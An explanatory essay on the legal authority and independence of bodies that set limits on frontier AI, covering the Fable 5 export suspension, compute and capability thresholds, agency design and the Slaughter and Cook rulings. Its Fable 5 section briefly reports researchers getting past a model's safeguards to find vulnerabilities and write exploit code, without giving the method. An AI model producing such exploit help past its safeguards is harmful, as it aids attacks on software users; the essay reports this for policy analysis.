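# Who may set binding limits on frontier AI: the independence and legal authority of threshold-setting bodies

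## What a threshold-setting body does

Laws on advanced artificial intelligence mostly apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A threshold-setting body is any agency, panel or private organization that proposes, sets or changes the definition of where the frontier begins or, if the law forbids anything, the point at which a model becomes too dangerous to train or release. The European Union gives most of this work to its executive, the European Commission. In the United States, bills such as the FRONTIER Act would give it to government bodies, while rival proposals would give much of it to a supervised industry body. Constitutional and administrative law determine how independent such a body can be of the president or government of the day, and how much a legislature may delegate to it.

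### The Fable 5 episode

In June 2026 the US government stopped a frontier model without a threshold-setting body. On June 9, the AI company Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which ran on the same underlying model. It released Fable 5 to the public with heavy safeguards against use in hacking, and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive security work. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company said the government had helped test Fable 5 beforehand and had approved its release.

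Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it switched the models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models. According to Anthropic, the order was prompted by a report from Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, set out the two sides in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). David Sacks, the former White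 House AI czar, said the flaw was grave and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique was narrow and had found a few minor bugs that were already known.

Anthropic complied with the directive but objected to it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it wrote that applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments." It accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted the process set out in law. It later ran the exploit demonstration on eight other models, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight could reproduce it. Anthropic ran this test itself while it was a party to the dispute, but if the result is right, a threshold set at what Amazon's researchers demonstrated would have covered many models that nobody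 asked developers to withdraw.

The legal instrument was an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a single company that it now needs a license to export something. The department's authority to send this one is doubtful. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that people who prompt a model and read its replies never receive the model itself, so there may have been no export. Lutnick also applied the regulation he cited to foreign nationals in general, although it concerns military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries. On June 23, a company called Legion Legaltech sued.

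Talks ended the shutdown before any court did. On June 26 Lutnick let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again but reserved the right to change the list "at any time," as Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 he lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. According to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026), it had also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for these models and future ones.

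A cabinet secretary imposed a limit, relaxed it and removed it within three weeks, and developers could never look up what the limit was. Rozenshtein called the order a "standardless export letter." Anthropic wrote that governments have no agreed standard for when a safeguard failure should make them act. The White House had also asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. Without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may have only private, one-off directives to use, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

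The government was preparing a threshold. Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs the director of the National Security Agency to determine, using classified tests of hacking ability, when a model counts as a "covered frontier model." Developers may then voluntarily submit such models for up to 30 days of government inspection before other trusted partners get them. The same section states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing. The White House finished the framework by early August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

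This degree of secrecy is a choice. Michelle De Mooy, a policy consultant, notes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) that export rules for encryption and computer hardware long set public numerical thresholds, such as key lengths in bits, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. A company could work out its obligations without knowing how the government tested anything.

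### Coverage thresholds and safety limits

A coverage threshold determines which models or developers a law applies to. A safety limit is the point beyond which nobody may train, release or use a model without permission or added safeguards. People often confuse the two, partly because the same figure can serve as either.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, set a coverage threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer whose model exceeded it had to report to the government, and could then carry on. If a statute forbade training above 10^26 operations without a license, the same number would be a safety limit, and mistakes in setting it would be far more serious. A coverage threshold that is too low makes some harmless developers fill in forms, but a safety limit can keep a useful product off the market if it is too low, or allow the release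 of a dangerous one if it is too high.

Under these definitions, the June 12 letter imposed a safety limit without a coverage threshold, because Lutnick named two models and did not restrict any comparable ones. Executive Order 14409 sets a coverage threshold, its "covered frontier model," but does not require developers whose models cross it to do anything.

### Computation or capability

Either kind of threshold needs a unit of measurement. Training computation is popular because people can count it. Developers can also estimate it before training starts, so a law can apply before the model exists. Its weakness is that it measures risk only indirectly. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, describes it as a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk.

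A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do, such as finding and exploiting software flaws without help. This removes one source of guesswork, but good tests of general-purpose models are hard to build, and testers generally cannot run them until the model is trained. A capability threshold therefore suits a rule about release much better than a rule about training.

Drafters have tried combining different units in one threshold, where the choice between "or" and "and" changes which models are covered. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, at one stage covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations *or* likely to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much computation, so it included efficient models that used less. The final text dropped the performance test and covered only models above 10^26 operations *and* above $100 million in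 training cost, which excluded models that had become cheap to train.

It is also unclear what to count as training computation. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), ask whether the total should include the computation a developer uses to generate artificial training data or to repeat part of a run that crashed. Refinement after the main training run used to take about 1% of the total, but by mid-2025 industry observers estimated 10 to 20%. Some models also do better when given more time on each question, which adds nothing to the training total. Ball and Ramakrishnan's example is OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell outside SB 1047.

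### Why a fixed line ages

Suppose a law covers every model trained using more than 10^26 operations. A developer trains model A using 2 × 10^26 operations, so the law covers it. Better methods later let another developer train model B to the same capability with a tenth of the computation. Model B took 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold, so the law does not cover it, although it can do everything that worried the legislature about model A.

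Lowering the threshold to 10^25 operations would cover model B, but it would also cover model C, which was trained with the old methods and is much weaker than the other two models. Models B and C both used 2 × 10^25 operations, so no compute threshold can separate them. Whoever revises the threshold may eventually need permission to change the unit as well as the number.

A threshold can also become outdated by covering too much. As computation gets cheaper, a figure that only a few rich companies could reach becomes routine, and regulators end up reading paperwork about ordinary products. This happened to US export controls on supercomputers in the 1990s. The rules defined a supercomputer by its theoretical operations per second, and the Clinton administration had to raise the figure repeatedly as commercial machines overtook it. Eventually the measure itself lost most of its meaning, and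 the Institute for Law & AI paper describes the controls as "ineffective at best" for several years afterward.

This is why drafters usually give someone the power to change the threshold. Under the final version of SB 1047, a state agency could have set new compute figures from 2027, and the original figures would have applied until it did. Only the legislature could have changed the $100 million floor. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission amend the Act's presumptive threshold of 10^25 operations. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026), Mark Thomas proposes starting at 10^26, which he says only a handful of models on the market exceed. A government supervisor would update the figure and eventually replace it with a capability test.

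Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that even experts could keep a compute threshold useful by updating it if training compute keeps getting worse as a guide to what models can do. They would rather apply rules to companies than to models, using a measure such as annual spending on AI research. This would avoid most of the problems with counting operations, but someone would still have to set the spending threshold and keep it current.

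### The legal vocabulary

A statute is a law passed by a legislature. An agency is a government organization, such as the Commerce Department, that carries out statutes. Through delegation, a legislature uses a statute to give an agency the power to issue binding rules, called regulations. The US Constitution restricts who may appoint officers, who are people holding continuing federal posts with significant legal authority. In judicial review, a court checks whether an agency or official stayed within the statute and the Constitution, and it can set the decision aside if they did not.

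### Five acts

Setting a threshold involves five acts that different people can perform: measuring a model, proposing a limit, adopting it, applying it to a specific model, and punishing violations. In the Fable 5 case, Amazon's researchers, Anthropic, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department unit that evaluates models, each did some of the measuring. Nobody proposed a general limit. In a single letter, Lutnick adopted a limit, applied it, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations.

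The law treats these acts differently, roughly according to how directly each changes someone's rights. Measuring changes no one's rights, so a university or a company can do it as lawfully as a government laboratory. The measurer's position still matters in practice. In November the Associated Press reported, in *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad de la IA*, that CAISI, which the government has renamed, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

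Outsiders can also propose a threshold, as long as the official who receives the proposal is really free to reject it. But adopting a threshold creates duties for everyone it covers, so the adopter needs delegated power. A US agency that adopts a threshold by regulation must usually publish a draft, take public comments, respond to them, and wait at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. This process can take several months to several years, which is a problem when models improve every few months. Agencies can skip steps for good cause, and Congress can shorten the process by statute.

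Applying a threshold to a named model depends on facts about that model, and the developer will generally want notice, reasons and a chance to contest the decision. An "is informed" letter takes effect at once, without prior public rulemaking. Punishing violations involves prosecutors, agency tribunals and courts, and private bodies have a weak legal basis for imposing penalties alone. Thomas wants an industry body to do most of the day-to-day enforcement, but would also let the government supervisor enforce the rules directly, because giving the industry body exclusive power would raise constitutional problems.

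## What independence means, and the case for and against it

An official who adopts a threshold can be more independent of current politicians in some respects than in others. Someone with a secure job may still need White House approval for every rule, and someone who can write rules freely may run out of money. A legislature that wants an independent threshold-setting body has to decide on job security, rule approval and funding separately.

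### Six protections

Control over appointments is one protection. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) supervises the firms that audit public companies. Its five members are chosen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, rather than by the president. As Feinstein (2017) notes in *Designing Executive Agencies for Congressional Influence*, the statute also requires that exactly two members be current or former certified accountants. This gives the board some accounting expertise while keeping the profession in a minority.

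Members may also be protected from dismissal. By statute, the president may remove a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office," so a disagreement about policy is not grounds for removal. Lawyers call this restriction for-cause removal protection.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau illustrates three more protections. Congress created it in 2010 inside the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, but barred the Fed from intervening in the bureau's proceedings, so the Fed had no veto over its decisions. The Fed also had no say over whom the bureau hired. It had to give the bureau whatever money the bureau reasonably needed, so the bureau did not depend on Congress's annual spending bills.

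Access to facts gets less attention. The Office of Management and Budget, part of the president's executive office, often coordinates what agencies tell Congress, so the president can influence which expert findings legislators hear. *Congressional Control of Agency Expertise*, a note in the Virginia Law Review, collects statutes that let agencies report to Congress directly. An AI body would also have difficulty getting facts because private companies hold the models and the government classifies some of the tests. A body with the other five protections could still do little if developers withheld unreleased models and the National Security Agency withheld its test results.

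Few agencies have every feature associated with independence. Datla and Revesz (2013), in *Deconstructing Independent Agencies (and Executive Agencies)*, surveyed the founding statutes of federal agencies for seven such features, including fixed terms, seats balanced between the parties, and the power to go to court without the Justice Department. They found that no feature is shared by every agency called independent, not even for-cause removal protection, and that many executive agencies have some of the seven. They concluded that agencies lie on a spectrum, and that courts should not infer one protection from the presence of another. On that view, calling an AI commission "independent" in a bill settles little, and drafters who want it to control its own budget, for example, have to write that into the bill.

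### Independent of whom

A body can be independent of the president, of the legislature, or of the industry it regulates, and gaining one kind can cost another.

Elena Kagan (2001), then a law professor and now a Supreme Court justice, pointed out that insulating an agency from the president "will tend to enhance Congress's own authority" over it. An agency that cannot count on the president to defend it has more reason to please the congressional committees it still depends on for money and legislation.

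Feinstein tested a version of this idea, that Congress oversees agencies more when the president has less control over them. He counted the oversight hearings that congressional committees held between 1991 and 2006 on problems at 271 agencies, and found that agencies with independent features faced fewer hearings, not more. His estimates imply that fixed terms for an agency's leaders were associated with roughly a quarter fewer hearings in the House. In the Senate, that difference disappeared once he accounted for other features, but limits on whom the president could appoint were still associated with about 30% fewer hearings.

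Hearings are only one way Congress influences agencies, and a committee has little reason to hold one on an agency that already does what the committee wants. Congress also does not assign these protections at random. So the result weakens Kagan's point without refuting it. It also suggests a different worry, that a well-insulated body may answer to nobody in particular. In earlier work, Feinstein found that problems became about a fifth less likely to recur after a hearing, so less oversight is likely to let more problems recur.

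The regulated industry can also gain from a regulator's independence. Reformers in the early twentieth century designed regulatory commissions to bring expertise into government. By the 1960s, Datla and Revesz write, it was clear that these commissions, like executive agencies, suffered from capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. The remedy proposed at the time was more presidential control.

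An AI body would face an early choice between independence from politicians and independence from developers. Fees from developers would free it from Congress's annual budget vote, but a handful of companies would then pay for everything it did. Requiring members to have technical experience would stop a president from appointing loyalists who know nothing about AI, but it would also favor people who have worked at frontier developers and may want to go back.

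### The argument for insulating thresholds

The usual case for an independent threshold-setting body runs as follows:

1. Limits on AI impose visible costs now in return for uncertain benefits later.
2. Elected leaders give those later benefits too little weight.
3. Experts with secure jobs would give them proper weight.
4. Therefore experts with secure jobs should set the thresholds.

Economists worked out a similar argument for central banks. A government promises low inflation, and workers and firms set wages and prices accordingly. The government then has a reason to break its promise, because unexpectedly loose money creates jobs in the short run. Workers and firms see this coming and raise wages and prices in advance, so the country ends up with inflation and no extra jobs. Economists call this the time inconsistency problem. In 1985 Kenneth Rogoff proposed addressing it by handing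 monetary policy to an independent central banker who dislikes inflation more than the typical voter does.

The same thing could happen with a safety limit. Suppose a government announces a ban on releasing models that can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack. A year later, a leading developer finishes such a model after spending billions on it. Customers are waiting, and a foreign rival is about to release something similar. The government will be tempted to grant an exception. If developers expect one, they have less reason to spend money on safeguards beforehand.

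The Fable 5 shutdown fits the claim about drawbacks and benefits. Users lost the models at once, and the benefit, if there was any, was that some foreign misuse never happened. But a limit on hacking ability might prevent attacks within weeks of a release, well inside a president's term. The claim is more convincing for dangers that no existing model poses.

The evidence that elected leaders undervalue later benefits is mostly indirect. *Long run inflation* (Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Drechsel, which found that personal contact between presidents and Fed chairs can raise inflation strongly and persistently, as the argument predicts. The Fable 5 letter fits the argument less well, because the president's own commerce secretary imposed a limit. If Anthropic was right that eight other models could do the same thing, he was too strict with one company's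 models. He reversed himself within three weeks. Political control may make limits erratic as well as lax. *Testing the Independence Hypothesis* (Jones, Lindley and Smith, 2025) cites Matthew Stephenson's argument that separating agencies from politics makes policy steadier. This may be the better reason to insulate AI thresholds from politics, and it applies even if politicians are not short-sighted.

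The claim about experts is the weakest of the premises. Job security protects whatever views the expert already holds. Rogoff's central banker had to be both independent and unusually averse to inflation. An independent AI commissioner who thought the risks were overblown could act on that view for years. Secure experts may also err toward caution, because the public will blame a commissioner for a disaster that follows an approval but will rarely notice a useful product that never reached the market.

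### Does job security change what regulators do?

In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down the PCAOB members' protection from dismissal, while similar agencies kept theirs. Jones and colleagues compared how often members left before their terms ended at the PCAOB and at seven other agencies, before and after the ruling. If the rates of early departure moved together until 2010 and then diverged, the ruling is the likely cause.

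The loss of protection had no visible effect for eight years. Then, from June 2018 to March 2023, it raised the risk of an early departure by 373%, to nearly five times what it would otherwise have been. All five board members left early between November 2020 and March 2023, some because the SEC removed them.

Jones and colleagues think that job protection is redundant while both parties want to leave an agency alone, and starts to matter once the agency becomes a partisan issue. This would explain the long delay. If they are right, an AI body with support from both parties could work well for years without legal protection and then suddenly need it. But the dataset includes only nine early departures from the PCAOB, and the effect was not statistically significant when averaged over the entire period after 2010. The study also measured who left, and did not examine whether the board's decisions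 changed.

Broader comparisons offer less support for independence. Neal Devins and David Lewis surveyed leaders at independent and other agencies and found, in Jones and colleagues' summary, that the independent agencies were not particularly expert, influential or independent. Their study was descriptive, so it cannot show what those agencies would have been like without their protections.

### What central banks can and cannot show

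Researchers can measure central banks' results as well as their staffing. Athanasopoulos and colleagues scored central bank laws in 155 countries from 1972 to 2023 on a scale from 0 (no independence) to 1 (full independence). They estimate that moving from the lowest quarter of the scale to the highest would eventually cut annual inflation by about 3.7 percentage points in an advanced economy and 10.3 points in a developing one.

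Countries determined to fight inflation may be more likely to make their central banks independent, which would make independence look more effective than it is. The researchers tried to correct for this with instrumental variables, a statistical method for separating a reform's effect from the reasons a country adopted it. They also describe the earlier evidence as conflicting. Independence probably helps central banks control inflation, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

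The argument for independent central banks is harder to apply to AI. A central bank has a narrow goal, and official statistics soon show whether it has missed. There is no comparable regular statistic for catastrophic AI risk. If an AI body sets a limit and no disaster follows, the public cannot easily tell whether the limit worked or was unnecessary. Voters and legislators would then have little basis for judging whether the experts deserved their independence.

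Central bank reforms also work slowly. In a European Central Bank analysis, the average reform raised credibility (how closely inflation matched official targets) by 6% after ten years (Cyprus Mail, *ECB warns central bank independence key to price stability*, 2026). An AI threshold may be out of date within a year or two, so a new body would have to make its most important decisions long before it had earned a reputation for keeping its word.

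The central bank analogy supports insulating a body that has a narrow task and a goal that outsiders can check. Measuring models and converting a stated level of danger into a test score are both tasks of this kind. The analogy applies much less well to deciding how much danger the public should accept.

### The case for accountability

Choosing an acceptable level of risk means weighing lives, profits, scientific progress and military advantage against one another. Experts can predict the likely effects of a given limit, but they have no special standing to decide what the limit should be. Even central bankers face this objection. Issing (2026) observes in *Independence of the central bank* that central bank independence remains disputed despite its record on inflation.

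Kagan made the fullest case for putting the president in charge. She argued that people can see what a president does and assign blame for it, whereas a bureaucracy is hard to see into. She also argued that presidents answer to a national electorate, and that even one who cannot run again cares about a legacy and a successor. She admitted that elections reveal almost nothing about what voters think of obscure regulations. But without the president, she argued, agency staff, interest groups and members of congressional committees shape decisions, and none of them represents the whole country.

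The Supreme Court relied on similar reasoning in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), holding that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. Kagan joined the dissent. Her 2001 article had argued that presidential control usually makes for better government, not that the Constitution requires it. In a 2020 opinion that Jones and colleagues quote, she wrote that Congress might have been right or wrong to expect that protecting officials from dismissal would improve regulation, but that the elected branches had made the choice.

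Her case also depends on presidents acting in the open. She preferred President Clinton's public orders to agencies over President Reagan's quieter influence, because the public could hold Clinton responsible. The government's recent handling of frontier AI falls short of this standard, and so loses much of the accountability that is supposed to justify presidential control. The commerce secretary sent his order to Anthropic in a private letter, and months later the White House had still not published its framework for testing models.

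*Rethinking Presidential Administration*, a 2021 Legal Planet blog post written at the end of President Trump's first term, argues that Kagan was right about the benefits of presidential control but wrong about the risks. White House staff care about costs, benefits and the president's agenda, and only the agency is committed to the statute it carries out. For AI thresholds, this matters most when a president dislikes a strict law passed by an earlier Congress.

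Congress can meet part of the accountability objection by making the value judgment itself. It could specify in a statute which harms matter and how likely they must be to justify a limit, and leave experts to find the matching threshold. But the vaguer the statute is, the more of that judgment the experts make for everyone else.

### The national security claim

Defenders of presidential control also argue that limits on frontier AI models are national security decisions and therefore belong to the president. They say that the relevant facts may be classified, that a foreign government may be about to obtain the model, and that a commission that must publish drafts and take comments would be too slow. Executive Order 14409 follows this logic by having the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as covered frontier models.

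The claim is convincing for an emergency order about a specific adversary, but much less so for a general threshold that applies to every developer for a year or more. Such a threshold affects hospitals, software companies and researchers, and setting one rarely requires up-to-date intelligence about foreign adversaries. Nuclear reactors also raise security concerns, yet Congress assigned their safety to a commission whose members are protected from removal at will.

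Calling a decision a matter of national security also tends to reduce scrutiny of it. Feinstein found that agencies working on defense, foreign affairs or international development faced roughly 40% fewer Senate hearings than others. The gap in the House was smaller and less certain. If Congress moved AI thresholds into the security agencies, it would probably pay less attention to the thresholds just as the president gained more control over them.

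### Erosion before the Supreme Court ruled

Formally independent agencies had already lost much of their practical independence by the time the Court decided *Slaughter* in June 2026. On February 18, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14215, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (2025). The order weakened most of the agencies' protections other than those against removal, though it fired nobody.

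An executive order now requires independent agencies to send their significant draft and final rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House's regulatory reviewer, before publishing them. The Office of Management and Budget sets performance standards for the agencies' heads. It can also adjust how the agencies spend their money and, where the law allows, forbid spending on particular activities. Each agency must create a post for a White House liaison. The president's and attorney general's legal opinions bind all executive branch employees. The order exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy but covers its supervision of banks.

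Under these rules, the executive branch could constrain an independent AI commission even if every commissioner had a secure job. If the commission drafted a new capability threshold, the White House would review it before the public saw it. OMB could tell the commission to stop spending money on one category of tests. If the attorney general concluded that the statute permits only compute thresholds, the commission's lawyers could not argue otherwise in court.

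The change may have been smaller than it looks. *The Sad Myth of Independent Agencies*, an article from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), argues that the order merely formalized existing practice, since the Federal Trade Commission had already aligned its agenda closely with President Biden's White House. Datla and Revesz argued in 2013 that a president could require this kind of review of any agency unless Congress forbade it. But an agency's leaders can refuse informal influence much more easily than a binding order.

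Four months later Trump tested the protection against dismissal by firing a Democratic member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC may be the closest US model for a regulator that sets safety limits on AI, because it licenses a valuable technology that could, in rare cases, cause a disaster, and critics blame it for visible delays. One of Trump's executive orders had faulted it for failing to approve commercial reactors in recent decades, the Washington Examiner reported in *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*.

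On June 13, 2025, Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), received an email that ended his appointment "effective immediately" and gave no reason. Trump had appointed him in 2020, NOTUS (2025) reported, and his current term ran through 2029. No president had fired a commissioner since the NRC began work in 1975. Hanson said the dismissal was "without cause" and contrary to law. A White House spokesperson told NPR that organizations work better "when leaders are rowing in the same direction" (*President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 2025), but that was not a ground for removal under the statute.

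The firing shows that a president was willing to ignore a statutory protection at a safety regulator whose caution was holding up a policy he wanted. It does not prove that reactors became less safe, or that the NRC had struck the right balance before. The American Nuclear Society (2025), a professional body that supports building more reactors, also objected, warning that arbitrary removals create regulatory uncertainty and could delay the expansion Trump wanted.

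## Whether the president may dismiss the members

When Trump fired Hanson in June 2025, a 90-year-old precedent let Congress protect the heads of multimember agencies from dismissal. The U.S. Supreme Court overruled that precedent in *Trump v. Slaughter* on June 29, 2026. Congress can still create an AI commission with the power to forbid training runs, but it almost certainly cannot stop a president from firing the commissioners for decisions he dislikes.

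### From Myers to Seila Law

The Constitution sets out how presidents appoint officers and how Congress can impeach them, but it has no general rule on who may fire them. In the leading early case, *Myers v. United States* (1926), President Wilson had fired a postmaster without getting the Senate's consent, which a statute required. The postmaster sued for back pay and lost. Chief Justice Taft wrote that a president who must see the laws carried out has to be able to remove the people who carry them out for him.

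In *Myers*, the Senate had claimed a share in the decision to remove. The statute in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) instead left removal to the president but limited his reasons. President Roosevelt fired William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), two years into a seven-year term and gave no cause. Humphrey soon died, and his executor sued for his pay. The Court ruled unanimously against Roosevelt. It reasoned that the FTC exercised no executive power, because it helped Congress by investigating and reporting, and helped the courts by recommending remedies in antitrust cases. The Court called these functions "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial." Congress later created dozens of agencies on the same model.

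The Court later refused to extend the precedent to new structures. *Free Enterprise Fund* (2010) concerned the accounting oversight board, whose members the SEC could remove only for cause. Everyone assumed that the president could likewise remove SEC commissioners only for cause, so two layers of protection separated him from the board. The Court struck down the board members' protection. In *Seila Law* (2020) it struck down the protection of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's single director, but Chief Justice John Roberts suggested that Congress could fix the problem by turning the bureau into a multimember commission. Until June 2026, anyone designing an independent AI regulator could have followed that suggestion.

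### The Slaughter decision

Trump first nominated Rebecca Slaughter, a Democrat, to the FTC in 2018. In March 2025 he fired her and the commission's other Democrat, Alvaro Bedoya. He alleged no misconduct but wrote that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and he claimed authority under Article II, the part of the Constitution on the presidency. Two lower courts sided with Slaughter because *Humphrey's Executor* had involved the same agency and the same statute. The Supreme Court took the case before the appeals court had finished with it, and ruled 6–3 for Trump.

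Roberts, writing for the majority, began with the text of Article II, which gives "the executive Power" to one president and requires him to take care that the laws are faithfully executed. Roberts reasoned that the president cannot do this alone, so he acts through subordinates who use his power. If he cannot fire a subordinate, that person is using his power against his wishes, and voters no longer know whom to blame. Roberts also quoted Kagan's 2001 remark that insulating officials from the president strengthens Congress, using it against Slaughter's side.

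He also relied on history. In 1789, when the First Congress was setting up a foreign affairs department, the draft bill stated that the president could remove its secretary. Members deleted the clause because it seemed to grant the president a power he already had. James Madison argued that removal preserved a "chain of dependence" running from the lowest officers up to the president, and from him to the public.

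Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Kagan and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, read the same history differently. She wrote that Parliament had often limited the English Crown's power to dismiss officials, and that nobody at the Constitutional Convention discussed removal. While urging ratification, Alexander Hamilton had written that the Senate's consent would be needed "to displace as well as to appoint." In her view, the First Congress decided only that a president can remove officers when the statute doesn't address removal. Roberts answered that if the power comes from the Constitution, a statute cannot reduce it.

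Sotomayor's account of the founding shows that the question was less settled than Roberts made it sound. Her other main argument was that Congress had been creating commissions with members protected from dismissal since 1887, with the agreement of more than a dozen presidents. Roberts gave that practice no weight. He compared it to the legislative veto, which let Congress cancel executive decisions without passing a law. Congress had written such vetoes into nearly 300 provisions over 50 years before the Court struck them down in 1983. His answer matters for AI because any tradition an AI regulator could cite is likely to be modern.

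### Three executive powers

Roberts identified three functions that make the FTC executive. It writes rules with the force of law, for example by defining which business practices are "unfair or deceptive." It investigates companies and decides cases against them in its own tribunals. It also sues in federal court and chooses which remedies to seek; one such suit led to a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon in 2025.

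The U.S. Supreme Court did not say whether one of these powers would have been enough. Its general language suggests so, because it said that an agency that carries out Congress's instructions against private parties exercises executive power, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it." Roberts wrote that all that remained of the 1935 *Humphrey's* case was the observation that an agency with no executive power may be independent, and that the Court overruled anything more that might be left of it.

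### What Part III-B leaves open

The opinion's limits are in a short passage labeled Part III-B. Justice Clarence Thomas declined to join it, which still left five votes.

Some offices that Congress creates have no executive power. Roberts cited *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), which had distinguished the power to sue from powers to investigate and inform, and he listed some congressionally chartered organizations, including the Boy Scouts and Georgetown University. He also wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own functions. A body that tested frontier models and reported the results to Congress could therefore probably have members protected from dismissal, but it could not order a developer to do anything. That protection would become doubtful if a statute made the test results automatically binding, because a high score would then change a developer's legal duties.

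The Court also left room for functions "traditionally handled outside the Executive Branch." As evidence, it would look at what the earliest Congresses and presidents did. Its one example was the Federal Reserve.

The Court also left open whether the president may dismiss judges of courts such as the Tax Court, who lack the life tenure that Article III of the Constitution gives ordinary federal judges. The parties had not briefed that issue. Congress might therefore create a tribunal, with members protected from dismissal, to hear developers' appeals against license refusals. The difficulty, as Sotomayor pointed out, is that the Court treats decisions by executive agencies as executive power too. A tribunal that only heard appeals would have a better chance of keeping its protection than a commission that also wrote the rules.

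### The powers outlast the protection

When a court finds one clause of a statute unconstitutional, it must decide whether the rest can stand, a question called severability. In his third footnote, Roberts noted that in earlier removal cases the Court had struck the invalid protection and left the agency's powers intact. A court would probably do the same with an AI statute. Congress might grant a commission sweeping authority because its members were protected from dismissal, and a court would then strike the protection and leave the authority with people the president can fire. Sotomayor called the result a "bait and switch" on Congress, which had created these agencies on the understanding that they would be independent.

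Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, shared some of this concern. He doubted that Congress would have given agencies so much power had it known that presidents would control them. Congress cannot easily take the power back, because a president is likely to veto the attempt, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Gorsuch wants courts to enforce stricter limits on how much lawmaking Congress may delegate.

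He also warned that the agencies' powers are more dangerous in combination. A business out of favor with the White House might survive one agency's investigation and then face a second agency's rule and a third's prosecution. A frontier developer could face a licensing commission, the FTC and the Commerce Department's export controls, all answering to one person.

If Congress would rather have no licensing power than one the president controls, drafters can address severability in the statute by providing that the power lapses if a court strikes down the commissioners' protection from removal. Roberts left the dissenters free to argue in a future case that Congress would have preferred no agency at all, and an explicit clause would be the best evidence of that preference. But the clause would also give developers a strong reason to challenge the protection in court, because winning would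 end the licensing.

### Cook and the meaning of cause

In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), issued the same day, the U.S. Supreme Court reached the opposite result for the Federal Reserve. Only Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh were in both majorities.

In August 2025 the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency accused Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, of mortgage fraud, saying she had claimed two homes at once as her principal residence before joining the Fed. Trump publicly demanded that she resign, and sent her a dismissal letter five days after the accusation became public. Her term ran until 2038, and no president had ever fired a Fed governor. A lower court ordered that she stay in office while she sued, and the Supreme Court left that order in place by a 5–4 vote.

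The Federal Reserve Act allows removal "for cause" without listing the causes. The government argued that any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence was sufficient, and that no court could review the president's judgment. Cook argued that only ineligibility for the job or poor performance in it qualified. The Court rejected both positions. Judges may review the cause, which must meet a "substantial threshold" that depends on how serious the misconduct was and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. The underlying question is whether the cause shows that the governor is unfit, or whether the president merely wants someone "more congenial." Roberts wrote that under a weaker test any past misstep could serve as a pretext, and that governors would know this when they voted.

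Cook was also entitled to notice before her removal. At a minimum, the president had to explain the evidence, give her a way to respond and set a deadline. An exchange of documents could meet these requirements, but a social media post did not. The Court did not decide whether she had committed fraud or whether the alleged fraud would be sufficient cause for removal. Trump may try again to remove her if he follows the proper procedure.

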